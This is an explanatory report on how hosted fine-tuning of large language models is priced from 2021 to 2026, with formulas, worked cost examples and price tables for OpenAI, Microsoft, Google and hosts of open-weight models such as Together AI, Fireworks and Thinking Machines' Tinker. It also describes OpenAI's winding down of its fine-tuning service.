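# Prices of commercial fine-tuning services for large language models, 2021 to 2026

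## How hosted fine-tuning is billed

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further on a customer's own data to change how the model behaves. A retailer might want a model that sorts complaints into its own forty categories, and a publisher might want one that writes summaries in its house style. Since 2021, AI companies have sold fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a custom version of its model on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to that version over the internet. The original is the base model, and the custom version is the tuned model.

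OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. It has stopped taking new fine-tuning customers, and active ones can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Google still sells fine-tuning, as do Together AI, Fireworks AI and Thinking Machines, three younger companies that work largely with open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the learned numbers that determine what it does), so any company can host and tune it.

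Nearly all these companies price by the token, a short chunk of text. Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service* puts a token at roughly four characters of ordinary English, so a million tokens is about eight novels. Training usually runs through the customer's file several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. The number of trained tokens is the file's token count multiplied by the number of epochs, and the training price is the charge per million trained tokens.

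The contents of the training file depend on the method. For supervised fine-tuning, it holds example inputs, each with the output the customer wants. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. For preference fine-tuning, each input comes with a better and a worse response, and the model learns to favor the better one, usually through an algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers, a grader (a small program or another model) scores them, and training favors the answers that score well. Because the model keeps generating text during training, the length of the file doesn't reliably indicate how much computation is needed, and OpenAI charges for this method by the hour, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*.

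### Why one copy of a model can serve many customers

The straightforward way to fine-tune a model is to update every weight. This produces a new model as large as the original, which someone has to keep loaded on expensive graphics processors (GPUs) for as long as the customer might want to call it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, now usually called an adapter. *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), proposed the method.

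A language model consists largely of big matrices. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the tuned layer computes

Wx + BAx

with B and A two thin matrices that training adjusts while W stays fixed. The saving is easy to work out for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns contains about 151 million numbers. If B and A are only four numbers thick (the "rank" in the method's name), they contain about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues added such corrections to only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file for one tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred tuned versions plus the shared model then need about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

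Disk space is cheap, though, and GPU time is not, so the bigger gain comes in serving. Most of the computation is in the term Wx, which involves only the shared weights, so a server can compute it for many customers' requests in one batch and add each customer's small BAx separately. Batching helps because a GPU that generates text one token at a time leaves much of its capacity idle. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) served thousands of adapters from a single GPU this way, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program whose LoRA support was then basic. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) had the same aim and was built around a single shared copy of the base model. It reached twelve times the throughput of existing systems and added two milliseconds per token. By October 2026, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) described thousands of adapters on one shared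 model as a feature of corporate cloud deployments.

An operator can also add BA into W permanently. That restores the base model's full speed, but it again produces a separate full-size model that needs its own GPU. Fireworks AI offers both arrangements and recommends the merged version to customers with only one tuned model to serve. According to Fireworks AI's *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?*, customers with several can load up to 100 adapters on one deployment if they accept some slowdown under heavy traffic.

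Thinking Machines found that LoRA, when well configured, can match the quality of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation, according to Hugging Face's summary, *LoRA Without Regret*. Microsoft uses LoRA to tune OpenAI's models.

The price of a fully tuned model has to cover the cost of its own GPUs, whether they are busy or not. A LoRA-tuned model on a shared server costs its host little more per token than the base model, at least when enough customers share the server. A company that charges several times the base price to use a tuned model is probably charging for something besides computation.

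### The charges, in order

Fine-tuning services now usually charge for training by the token, but Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, charged by the hour until June 2024. *Pricing Update* (AliciaFrame, 2024), the Microsoft blog post announcing the change, compared both methods on two real jobs with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a file of 45,000 tokens for three epochs took an hour and a half and cost $67.50 by the hour; it would have cost $1.08 by the token. Training on a file of 2.2 million tokens for one epoch cost $85 by the hour and would have cost about $18 by the token. The hourly bills work out to $500 and $39 per million trained tokens, respectively. Hourly billing made small experiments expensive and bills hard to predict. Some services still bill by the hour. Fireworks AI, for instance, charges per token for training on shared machines and per GPU hour for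 training on dedicated ones.

The customer then pays inference prices for each request to the tuned model, charged per token and at a higher rate for output than for input. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed tuned GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

Some companies also charge for the time a tuned model is hosted. Microsoft bills every hour that a model stays deployed, even if no one uses it. Together AI bills a dedicated endpoint by the minute until the customer shuts it down. OpenAI's price list has no hosting charge for tuned models, but their price per token is higher than the base model's. Which arrangement is cheaper depends on traffic. In *Save Big on Hosting Your Fine-Tuned Models on Azure OpenAI Service*, AliciaFrame (2024) defended Microsoft's fee, which had just fallen to $1.70 an hour for GPT-3.5 Turbo, by pointing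 out that Microsoft then charged only the base model's price per token. With eight input tokens for every output token, the post put the break-even against a service with a per-token surcharge at about 700,000 tokens an hour, a rate few small customers come near around the clock. That break-even implies a surcharge of about $2.40 per million tokens.

The last charge is for validation. Customers often keep some examples out of the training file and have the service test the model on them at intervals during training. Together AI counts these validation tokens too, once for every test. In an example from its documentation, a customer cancels a job after 1,000 training steps, when the service has processed 65.5 million training tokens. Ten tests on a validation set of 1 million tokens add another 10 million, or 13% of the total.

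### The formula and a standard job

Put together, the cost of a token-priced job is

cost = (file tokens × epochs × training price) + (validation tokens × number of evaluations × training price) + hosting + use

Services normally pack short examples together to fill the model's input window. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, if a customer turns packing off, the company counts every example at the maximum length. With a maximum length of 8,192 tokens, a thousand examples of 200 tokens each would then count as 8.2 million tokens per epoch instead of 200,000.

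To compare companies' prices, this report uses a standard job of training on a 1-million-token file for three epochs, with no validation set. That makes 3 million trained tokens. OpenAI charges $25 per million trained tokens for GPT-4.1, so the job costs 3 × $25 = $75. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, at $5 per million, it costs $15.

OpenAI's own arithmetic confirms the method. When it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, at $8 per million trained tokens, OpenAI gave the example of a 100,000-token file trained for three epochs, with an expected cost of $2.40. The formula gives 0.1 × 3 × $8, which is the same. (Together would charge more for a job that small, since most of its models now carry a $4 minimum.)

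The $75 covers only training. Evaluating the model ten times on a validation set of 100,000 tokens would add $25 at a company that bills for evaluation. Hosting can cost more than both. At Microsoft's 2024 rate of $1.70 an hour, keeping a model deployed for thirty days costs $1,224, even if no one uses it.

### Prompt caching

One reason to fine-tune a model is to make it cheaper to use. A customer who trains instructions and examples into the model no longer has to send them with every request, and OpenAI's early testers in 2023 shortened their prompts by up to 90%. Prompt caching also reduces the cost of these tokens, without any training.

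A model must process every token of a prompt before it answers, so it repeats the same work when many requests open with the same long instructions. With caching, the company stores the intermediate results for the shared opening and charges less for those tokens when later requests reuse them. The match must be exact and must start at the first token. OpenAI's discount was 50% when it introduced the feature, according to *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024). The discount is 75% for base GPT-4.1 and 95% for some of OpenAI's newest models.

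Its newer models also charge 1.25 times the normal input price for tokens that the first request stores in the cache. With a 90% discount on later reads, an opening shared by ten requests costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Where caching applies, an estimate of what a tuned model saves should use the cached price of the long prompt it replaces, because the full price would overstate the saving.

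### Two ratios and two kinds of trend

Token prices have changed so much across the industry that a training price means little on its own. Two ratios make prices easier to compare. The tuned-model markup is the inference price of a tuned model divided by that of its base model. OpenAI charges $2 for input and $8 for output on base GPT-4.1, and $3 and $12 on the tuned version, so the markup is 1.5 for both input and output. The training ratio is the training price divided by the base model's input price. For GPT-4.1, it is $25 / $2 = 12.5.

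Computation alone would suggest a training price two or three times the input price, rather than 12.5 times. Reading a token takes a forward pass through the model, and training adds a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. By the usual rule of thumb, the two passes together take about three times the arithmetic of the forward pass alone, or about twice with LoRA. Input prices include their own profit margin, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that $25 is some way above cost.

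Prices are also hard to compare over time because the product keeps changing. One approach is to track the price of a company's best tunable model at each date, which requires only price lists but ignores quality. OpenAI's price rose from $8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 to $25 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 is a much more capable model. Another approach is to track the price of a fixed level of ability. This is closer to what customers care about but much harder to measure, since ability after tuning depends on the task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match untuned GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks, so customers could get GPT-4's level of ability from the cheaper model for those tasks but not for others.

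Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models*, a guide for the university's researchers, reports a test in which models had to identify which of ten Reddit forums a post came from, with 98,000 training examples. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, went from 41% accuracy to 78% for less than $5 of training at Together. GPT-4.1 mini scored 79% without tuning and 89% after it, and its training and use together cost $85. For a customer content with 78%, the relevant price may be that of an untuned model. A price trend for a fixed level of ability would miss this if it covered only fine-tuning services.

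### What list prices leave out

These calculations use published prices, but many customers pay a different price. Some discounts are open to anyone who accepts worse terms. Microsoft has offered half-price training on spare capacity and 24 hours of free hosting for customers who want to evaluate a tuned model. OpenAI halves the token price of tuned GPT-4.1 for batch requests, which can wait for an answer, but doesn't discount training. It has also given discounts to customers who share their data with the company. In August 2026, a tuned version of its reasoning model o4-mini cost these customers $2 for input and $8 for output, instead of $4 and $16.

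Providers sometimes offer temporary discounts, which can be mistaken for lasting price cuts when they start and for price rises when they end. For example, several entries in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* carried a temporary 50% discount in November 2026. Large customers also negotiate private contracts. List prices are therefore best read as a ceiling, and as a fair guide to what a small customer without a contract pays.

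Per-token prices are not directly comparable between companies, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can produce quite different counts from the same file. If one company's tokenizer yields 20% more tokens than another's, its training price of $5 is equivalent to $6 in the other's tokens. Two companies whose prices differ by 10 or 20% may therefore charge the same amount to train on the same file. The gap in token counts tends to be wider for computer code and for languages other than English.

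## OpenAI's fine-tuning prices compared with its inference prices

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning as a beta in 2021, training was free and customers paid only for using the tuned model, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*. They could tune the three smaller versions of GPT-3, called Curie, Babbage and Ada, and had to apply for access to the largest, Davinci. After the free period ended on 8 December 2021, OpenAI charged half the base model's inference price for each trained token. Davinci's inference price was $60 per million tokens, so training it cost $30 per million.

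The table below lists prices from that date onward, in dollars per million tokens. Where input and output prices differ, the input price comes first.

| Date | Model | Training | Tuned model | Base model | Markup | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | GPT-3 Davinci | 30 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sep 2022 | GPT-3 Davinci | 30 | 120 | 20 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Aug 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 12 / 16 | 1.50 / 2 | 8 | 5.3 |
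| Nov 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 3 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 3 / 6 | 0.50 / 1.50 | 6 / 4 | 16 |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 25 | 3.75 / 15 | 2.50 / 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o mini | – | – | 0.15 / 0.60 | – | – |
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 25 | 3 / 12 | 2 / 8 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 0.80 / 3.20 | 0.40 / 1.60 | 2 | 12.5 |

The GPT-4o mini row has gaps because OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives no price for fine-tuning that model. For about a month, OpenAI offered every customer 2 million free training tokens a day on GPT-4o mini and 1 million on GPT-4o.

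The $120 price for tuned Davinci in the first row is inferred. Its earliest dated record is from late September 2022, when OpenAI (2022) listed it next to the $30 training price, but it very probably goes back to December 2021. For all four GPT-3 models on that list, the tuned price was exactly four times the training price, which OpenAI had set at half the base price of the time. The tuned price was therefore exactly twice that base price. By September 2022 the base prices had changed, and the tuned prices were no longer twice as high.

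### Why the markup rose and fell

Between the dates in the first two rows, OpenAI cut the price of base Davinci from $60 to $20 but did not change its fine-tuning prices, so both ratios tripled. It still charged $30 for training and $120 for using the fine-tuned model in early 2023, after it had launched GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2.

Something similar happened a year later with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tuned model launched in August 2023 at eight times the base price, the highest markup in the table. In November, OpenAI cut the tuned input price by three quarters and the output price by more than half, but kept the training price at $8. It cut the base price again in January 2024 and left tuned prices unchanged. By April, the tuned input price was again six times the base price.

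OpenAI lowered the markup again when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, and this reduction lasted longer than the earlier one. Using a tuned GPT-4o costs 1.5 times the base model's price. The multiple is also 1.5 for GPT-4.1, and it is 2 for GPT-4.1 mini. The cost of serving adapters could plausibly explain multiples of this size, but hardly a multiple of 8.

The ratio of training price to inference price, by contrast, rose. In December 2021, OpenAI charged half as much to train on a token as to process one at inference, although training takes two or three times as much computation. It presumably made up the difference through usage fees for tuned models, which were $120 per million tokens. With GPT-4.1, it collects much more of the money up front. The standard job cost $90 on Davinci, as much as using the tuned model for 750,000 tokens. On GPT-4.1 it costs $75, as much as 25 million input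 tokens.

### Annual rates of decline

Over the 3.35 years from 8 December 2021 to the release of GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the prices of OpenAI's best tunable model changed as follows.

| Price per million tokens | Davinci, Dec 2021 | GPT-4.1, Apr 2025 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $30 | $25 | −5% |
| Base model, input | $60 | $2 | −64% |
| Base model, output | $60 | $8 | −45% |
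| Tuned model, input | $120 | $3 | −67% |
| Tuned model, output | $120 | $12 | −50% |

The price of using a tuned model fell slightly faster than the price of using a base model, and the price of training barely fell. Measuring from September 2022 would widen the difference between the tuned and base declines, because OpenAI had already made its large cut to base Davinci's price by then, but not to tuned Davinci's.

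The 5% is the difference between two end points, and prices moved unevenly between them. Training on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $8 per million trained tokens, so the price of tuning OpenAI's newest widely available model dropped by almost three quarters and then tripled with GPT-4o. OpenAI opened GPT-4 to tuning only through an experimental program, but Microsoft charged $80 per million trained tokens for it in June 2024, according to AliciaFrame. Training prices therefore rose steeply if measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, but fell steeply if measured from GPT-4. Davinci to GPT-4.1 seems the fairest comparison, because each was the most capable model that OpenAI let ordinary customers tune at the time.

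The cheaper models show the same divergence, and more strongly. Curie and GPT-4.1 mini are the second-best models in the GPT-3 and GPT-4.1 families. In December 2021, Curie cost $3 to train, $12 to use when tuned and, by the half-price rule, $6 to use untuned. GPT-4.1 mini costs $5 to train, $0.80 to use when tuned and $0.40 untuned. Both input prices fell by a factor of 15, or 55% a year, while the training price rose by two thirds. A tuned model costs twice as much to use as an untuned one in both cases, but the ratio of the training price to the untuned input price rose from 0.5 to 12.5, as it did for the top models.

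### Prices at a fixed level of ability

GPT-4.1 is a far better model than Davinci, so these rates understate how much cheaper a given level of ability has become. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that decline for untuned models by choosing a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's result on a set of PhD-level science questions, finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitting a trend to the prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. For the score that GPT-3 achieved on a general knowledge test, the lowest price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or roughly tenfold each year.

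Later estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which reflects both the price of tokens and the number a model needs to reach an answer. It found that this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for models on the frontier of price and performance between April 2024 and late 2025. On the science questions, the yearly fall ranged from a factor of 1.7 for the lowest band of scores to 31 for the highest.

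*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a price index for the whole market instead of tracking only the cheapest models. At constant quality, list prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval about 10% to 60%), with no fall in 2026. Zhu also cites a much faster estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall at close to the faster rate. An index of the whole market falls more slowly because it also includes models that customers seeking the lowest price would not choose.

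There is no comparable index for training prices, but OpenAI's price list allows a rough one. In August 2023, OpenAI introduced davinci-002 as the replacement for Davinci. By October it cost $6 per million tokens to train, $12 to use when tuned and $2 to use untuned, according to a chart in the forum thread *Cost of Fine Tuned Model Usage*. Training was 80% cheaper than for Davinci in December 2021, tuned use was 90% cheaper and untuned use was 97% cheaper. From Davinci to GPT-4.1 mini, which is much more capable, the price of tuning a model at least as good as Davinci fell from $30 to $5 per million tokens. This is a fall by a factor of 1.7 a year, compared with about ten for untuned models in Epoch's data.

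Training has become cheaper for customers with modest needs, but much more slowly than inference. Zhu's findings on new models may explain why. The list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year on average, and nearly all the quality-adjusted decline came from new models that did more at a similar price. OpenAI's training prices could have fallen in the same way, but the company stopped adding models to its fine-tuning service. By May 2026, customers could choose only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, as one of them complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Both models were then a year old.

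### Reinforcement fine-tuning at $100 an hour

OpenAI charged $100 an hour for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, prorated to the second. It billed only for time spent in what it calls the core training loop (generating answers, grading them and updating the weights) and in any validation runs the customer had scheduled.

OpenAI didn't charge for checking the dataset, waiting for a machine to become available, loading the model or running safety tests on the finished product. In OpenAI's example, a job takes six hours from start to finish and the customer pays for four of them, or $400. OpenAI also didn't charge for work lost to a crash on its side. If a job saved its progress after two hours and such a crash stopped it an hour later, the customer paid $200.

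A customer could influence the bill in several ways:

- **Problems.** The model spends longer on hard questions, so a difficult dataset makes every step slower.
- **Computation per step.** A setting called the compute multiplier controls how much the model explores and reasons over each example.
- **Validation.** Frequent tests on many examples catch problems early but run on the same meter.
- **Graders.** A slow scoring program holds up the whole loop. A reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade as an ordinary one, and the customer also pays for the tokens that a model grader uses.

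The customer could pause or cancel at any time and pay only for the work done up to that point, which limited the financial risk of hourly billing. Even so, the $400 example cost as much as five standard jobs on GPT-4.1.

### The closure

According to its documentation, OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

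Tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base models, which can be soon after training. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions, and for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every model tuned from them. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned model for only eight days. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to run a retired model for longer by asking OpenAI's sales team.

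*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons for the shutdown. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that shut down in January. In September 2026, OpenAI listed Luna at a standard price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. (The November list also includes slower processing at half that price.) Tuned GPT-4.1 costs 30 times as much as Luna at the standard price for input and 24 times as much for output. Most of the gap in input prices comes from the base model's price, since GPT-4.1 costs 20 times as much as Luna even without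 tuning.

Prompt caching makes the difference larger. If a tuned GPT-4.1 needs only the 200 tokens of a customer's question, those tokens cost $0.0006. On Luna, the same amount would cover the question plus about 58,000 tokens of cached instructions and examples, at $0.01 per million cached tokens. Whether this added context would match the results of training depends on the task, and a customer would have to test it. But Luna's results would have to be considerably worse before the tuned model's price looked attractive.

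The claim about falling demand is harder to assess, because OpenAI was offering only old models to tune. If it had opened Luna to fine-tuning at GPT-4.1's price ratios, training would cost $1.25 per million tokens, the standard job would cost $3.75, and the tuned model would cost $0.15 for input. Customers comparing a tuned GPT-4.1 with an untuned newer model never had that option. Some of them suspected that OpenAI simply wanted its GPUs for other things. That is speculation, but it is compatible with the official explanation, because a service with few users on aging models is an obvious candidate for closure when computing capacity is short.

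### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft sells tuning of the same OpenAI models on different terms. Its old price sheet for GPT-3 listed training for Davinci at $84 an hour, hosting for the tuned model at $3 an hour (about $2,160 a month), and usage at the base price of $20 per million tokens. OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens to use a tuned Davinci model and nothing to host it. For customers who used more than 30,000 tokens an hour, hosting and usage together cost less at Microsoft.

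That advantage shrank as OpenAI's markup fell. In January 2025, Microsoft charged $1.70 an hour to host a tuned GPT-4o, according to *Hosting Costs?*, a customer's query (Truong-Jones, 2025). OpenAI's surcharge on tuned GPT-4o was then $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. With eight input tokens for every output token, and assuming Microsoft still charged the base price for use, a customer would need about a million tokens an hour to recover the hosting fee, more than thirty times the break-even traffic for Davinci.

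Microsoft is now the better choice because its service will last longer than OpenAI's. In February 2026, before OpenAI announced that it would close its service, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) promised Microsoft's existing customers that they could keep training both models until at least the end of September. Tuned versions of these models will run until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI turns off its own. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, Microsoft will allow training until it retires the base model and will keep tuned versions running for a year after that.

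davevoutila invites OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and their existing code. They would have to train the model again and then pay for hosting.

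## Prices at Google and at hosts of open-weight models

Training on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $80 per million tokens, and training on Gemini 2.5 Pro costs $25, but base input costs $1.25 for both. At OpenAI, by contrast, the price of using models fell steeply while the price of training on the best tunable one barely moved.

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from two editions of Google Cloud's price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* (mid-2025) and *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* (August 2026). Google priced Gemini 1.5 by the character, so its input prices assume four characters per token.

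| Model | Training | Base input | Training ratio | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 1.25 | 64 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 0.075 | 107 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 0.15 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1 | 0.075 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 1.25 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.30 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.50 | 0.10 | 15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.25 | 12 | 1.5 |
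| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 1.50 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

In mid-2025, input for Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.15, which made its training ratio 33. Google later doubled the input price but did not change the training price.

The 2026 list gives $0.003 for tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash in a table of prices per million tokens. The figure is almost certainly per thousand tokens, since that equals the $3 per million on the earlier list. If it were per million, the standard job would cost about one cent instead of $9.

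Google's training ratios have fallen to between 7 and 20, while OpenAI's rose from 0.5 to 12.5, so the two companies' ratios are now roughly the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same training price as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The ratio for the Flash models fell because the base models became more expensive. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 20 times as much for input as Gemini 1.5 Flash did, and its training price is more than three times that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

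Through Gemini 2.5, Google charged nothing extra for using a tuned model. From Gemini 3 on, a tuned model costs 1.5 times the base price, the same markup as on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore costs $2.25 for input and $13.50 for output. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is newer but cannot be tuned, costs $0.75 and $3.75 under a promotion that runs to the end of 2026. Google's customers, like OpenAI's, pay more for a tuned version of an older model than for the untuned newer model.

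### From size bands to a price for each model

Together AI used to set its training prices by the number of parameters (learned weights) in a model, as its *Fine-Tuning Pricing* explained in November 2025. In June 2026, *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*, from the price comparison site CostBench, listed supervised fine-tuning with LoRA at $0.48 per million tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters, $1.50 for 17 to 69 billion and $2.90 for 70 to 100 billion. Wyse's directory entry *Together AI* listed the same $0.48 rate in April. Full fine-tuning cost only 10 to 13% more than LoRA, although it needs about 50% more computation. Preference fine-tuning cost 2.5 times as much as supervised fine-tuning.

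By November 2026, Together AI had given each model its own rate and introduced the $4 minimum, which was not in CostBench's June listing. In June, the standard job on a model with 8 billion parameters cost $1.44. The minimum nearly triples that price unless the model is exempt.

Size bands suit older models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token, so their total size is a poor indicator of the computation they need. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them for each token.

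Fireworks also prices training by model. With its November 2026 list, readers can compare the prices of training and ordinary use for the same models, again in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Training | Ordinary input | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.55 | 3.00 | 10.9 |
| Muse Spark Open | 18.58 | 1.25 | 14.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 14.58 | 1.40 | 10.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8.89 | 0.15 | 59 |
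| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 4.98 | 0.30 | 16.6 |

These ratios are close to those of OpenAI and Google, except for that of GLM 5.3 Flash. Since these models are open-weight, high training ratios are not limited to companies that control the only copy of a model.

### Tinker's three charges

Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning through its Tinker service. The customer writes the training program, and Tinker runs the heavy computation on its own machines. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices for prefill (reading the prompt), sampling (generating the answer) and training (the forward and backward passes). Supervised fine-tuning mostly incurs the training charge, while reinforcement fine-tuning incurs all three because the model also generates answers.

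Sampling on Qwen3-8B costs three times as much as prefill because a GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time. Prompt caching cuts the prefill price by 80% on most models.

Thinking Machines prices mixtures of experts by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and costs $1.18 per million trained tokens. Qwen3.8-27B uses all its 27 billion and costs $4.10. The relation is loose, since Qwen3.8-27B has nine times as many active parameters but costs only 3.5 times as much. One reason may be that inactive parameters still occupy GPU memory. Commercial considerations probably matter too, because training costs $6.60 on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and $1.50 on the company's own Inkling 2 Small, although both have 17 billion active parameters.

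Longer examples also cost more per token to train on. The model processes each token using all the tokens before it, so the computation and memory per token grow with the length of the text. Training Kimi K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens with examples of up to about 32,000 tokens and $15.40 with examples of up to about 128,000. The higher limit doesn't change the price of prefill or sampling.

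Fireworks has the same three charges for training on shared machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also bases its price for reinforcement fine-tuning on three quantities, one of which is prefill. For the five most expensive models on Fireworks' list, training costs almost exactly three times as much as prefill, as the rule of thumb about forward and backward passes predicts. The training ratios are so much higher than three because prefill during a training session costs more than ordinary input. On Kimi K3, prefill costs $10.87 and ordinary input costs $3.

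Part of the difference may be technical. Fireworks' *Own your intelligence* says that during reinforcement fine-tuning, the machines that generate answers have to match the trainer's arithmetic very closely, because small numerical discrepancies can corrupt what the model learns. Ordinary inference can use less precise, cheaper number formats. Thinking Machines charges $1.87 for prefill on its Inkling model during training and $1 on its ordinary inference service, which runs the model in a compressed 4-bit format. Ordinary services also have more traffic to combine into batches.

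### Charges for running the tuned model

Fireworks lets customers run a tuned model on its shared servers or on dedicated GPUs. For shared servers, it refers customers to its inference rates. It bills dedicated GPUs by the second, at $8 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. A dedicated deployment shuts down by default after an hour without requests. Together bills by the minute and charged from $3.99 an hour for one H100 in April 2026, according to Wyse. Running one H100 continuously for 30 days would cost $2,873 at that rate and $5,760 at Fireworks.

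Thinking Machines offers ordinary inference only in beta and only for its Inkling models. Customers can download what they train and run it elsewhere. Storing saved versions on Tinker is free up to 100 gigabytes or 100 versions, whichever comes first, and a paid plan costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month, according to Thinking Machines' *What's new*.

### The price rises of 2026

On 17 July 2026, Thinking Machines raised most of its training prices by 10% and most of its prefill and sampling prices by 50%. Huynh (2026) published the new prices five days in advance in *Tinker Model Pricing* and reported that the company blamed the rising cost of computing. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker, but Huynh's training prices matched Tinker's for all nine of the listed models that still had a visible price in November.

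The training price of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose by 42% and its sampling price by 91%, while other prices fell. In May, Fireworks' *RL rollout cost comparison vs Tinker* listed Tinker's prices for Kimi K2.6 with long prompts as $5.15 for prefill and $12.81 for sampling. By November, both had fallen by 57%, to $2.21 and $5.49. The price of sampling on Qwen3.5-9B was due to rise to about $2 in July, but by November it was $0.81.

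Fireworks also raised its hourly rates between May and November, from $7 to $8 for an H100, from $10 to $13 for a B200 and from $12 to $15 for a B300. The B200 and B300 are newer Nvidia chips than the H100.

Some of Fireworks' token prices appear to follow Tinker's. Both companies charge $4.103 per million tokens to train Qwen3.8-27B. That price dates from July, when Tinker added 10% to its $3.73 price for the previous version, Qwen3.6-27B. Fireworks is unlikely to have matched it to a tenth of a cent by calculating its own costs. The two companies also charge identical amounts for training, prefill and sampling on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017.

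### What a reinforcement job costs

Suppose a customer wants to train Qwen3-8B on 8,000 answers, each 2,000 tokens long and written in response to a 500-token prompt. The job needs 4 million tokens of prefill, 16 million of sampling and 20 million of training. Sundial's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator* records Tinker's prices from 5 January 2026, so we can compare the bill before and after the July rise.

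| Charge | Qwen3-8B, Jan 2026 | Qwen3-8B, Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 4 million tokens | $0.52 | $0.78 | $24 |
| Sampling, 16 million tokens | $6.40 | $9.60 | $400 |
| Training, 20 million tokens | $8.00 | $8.80 | $640 |
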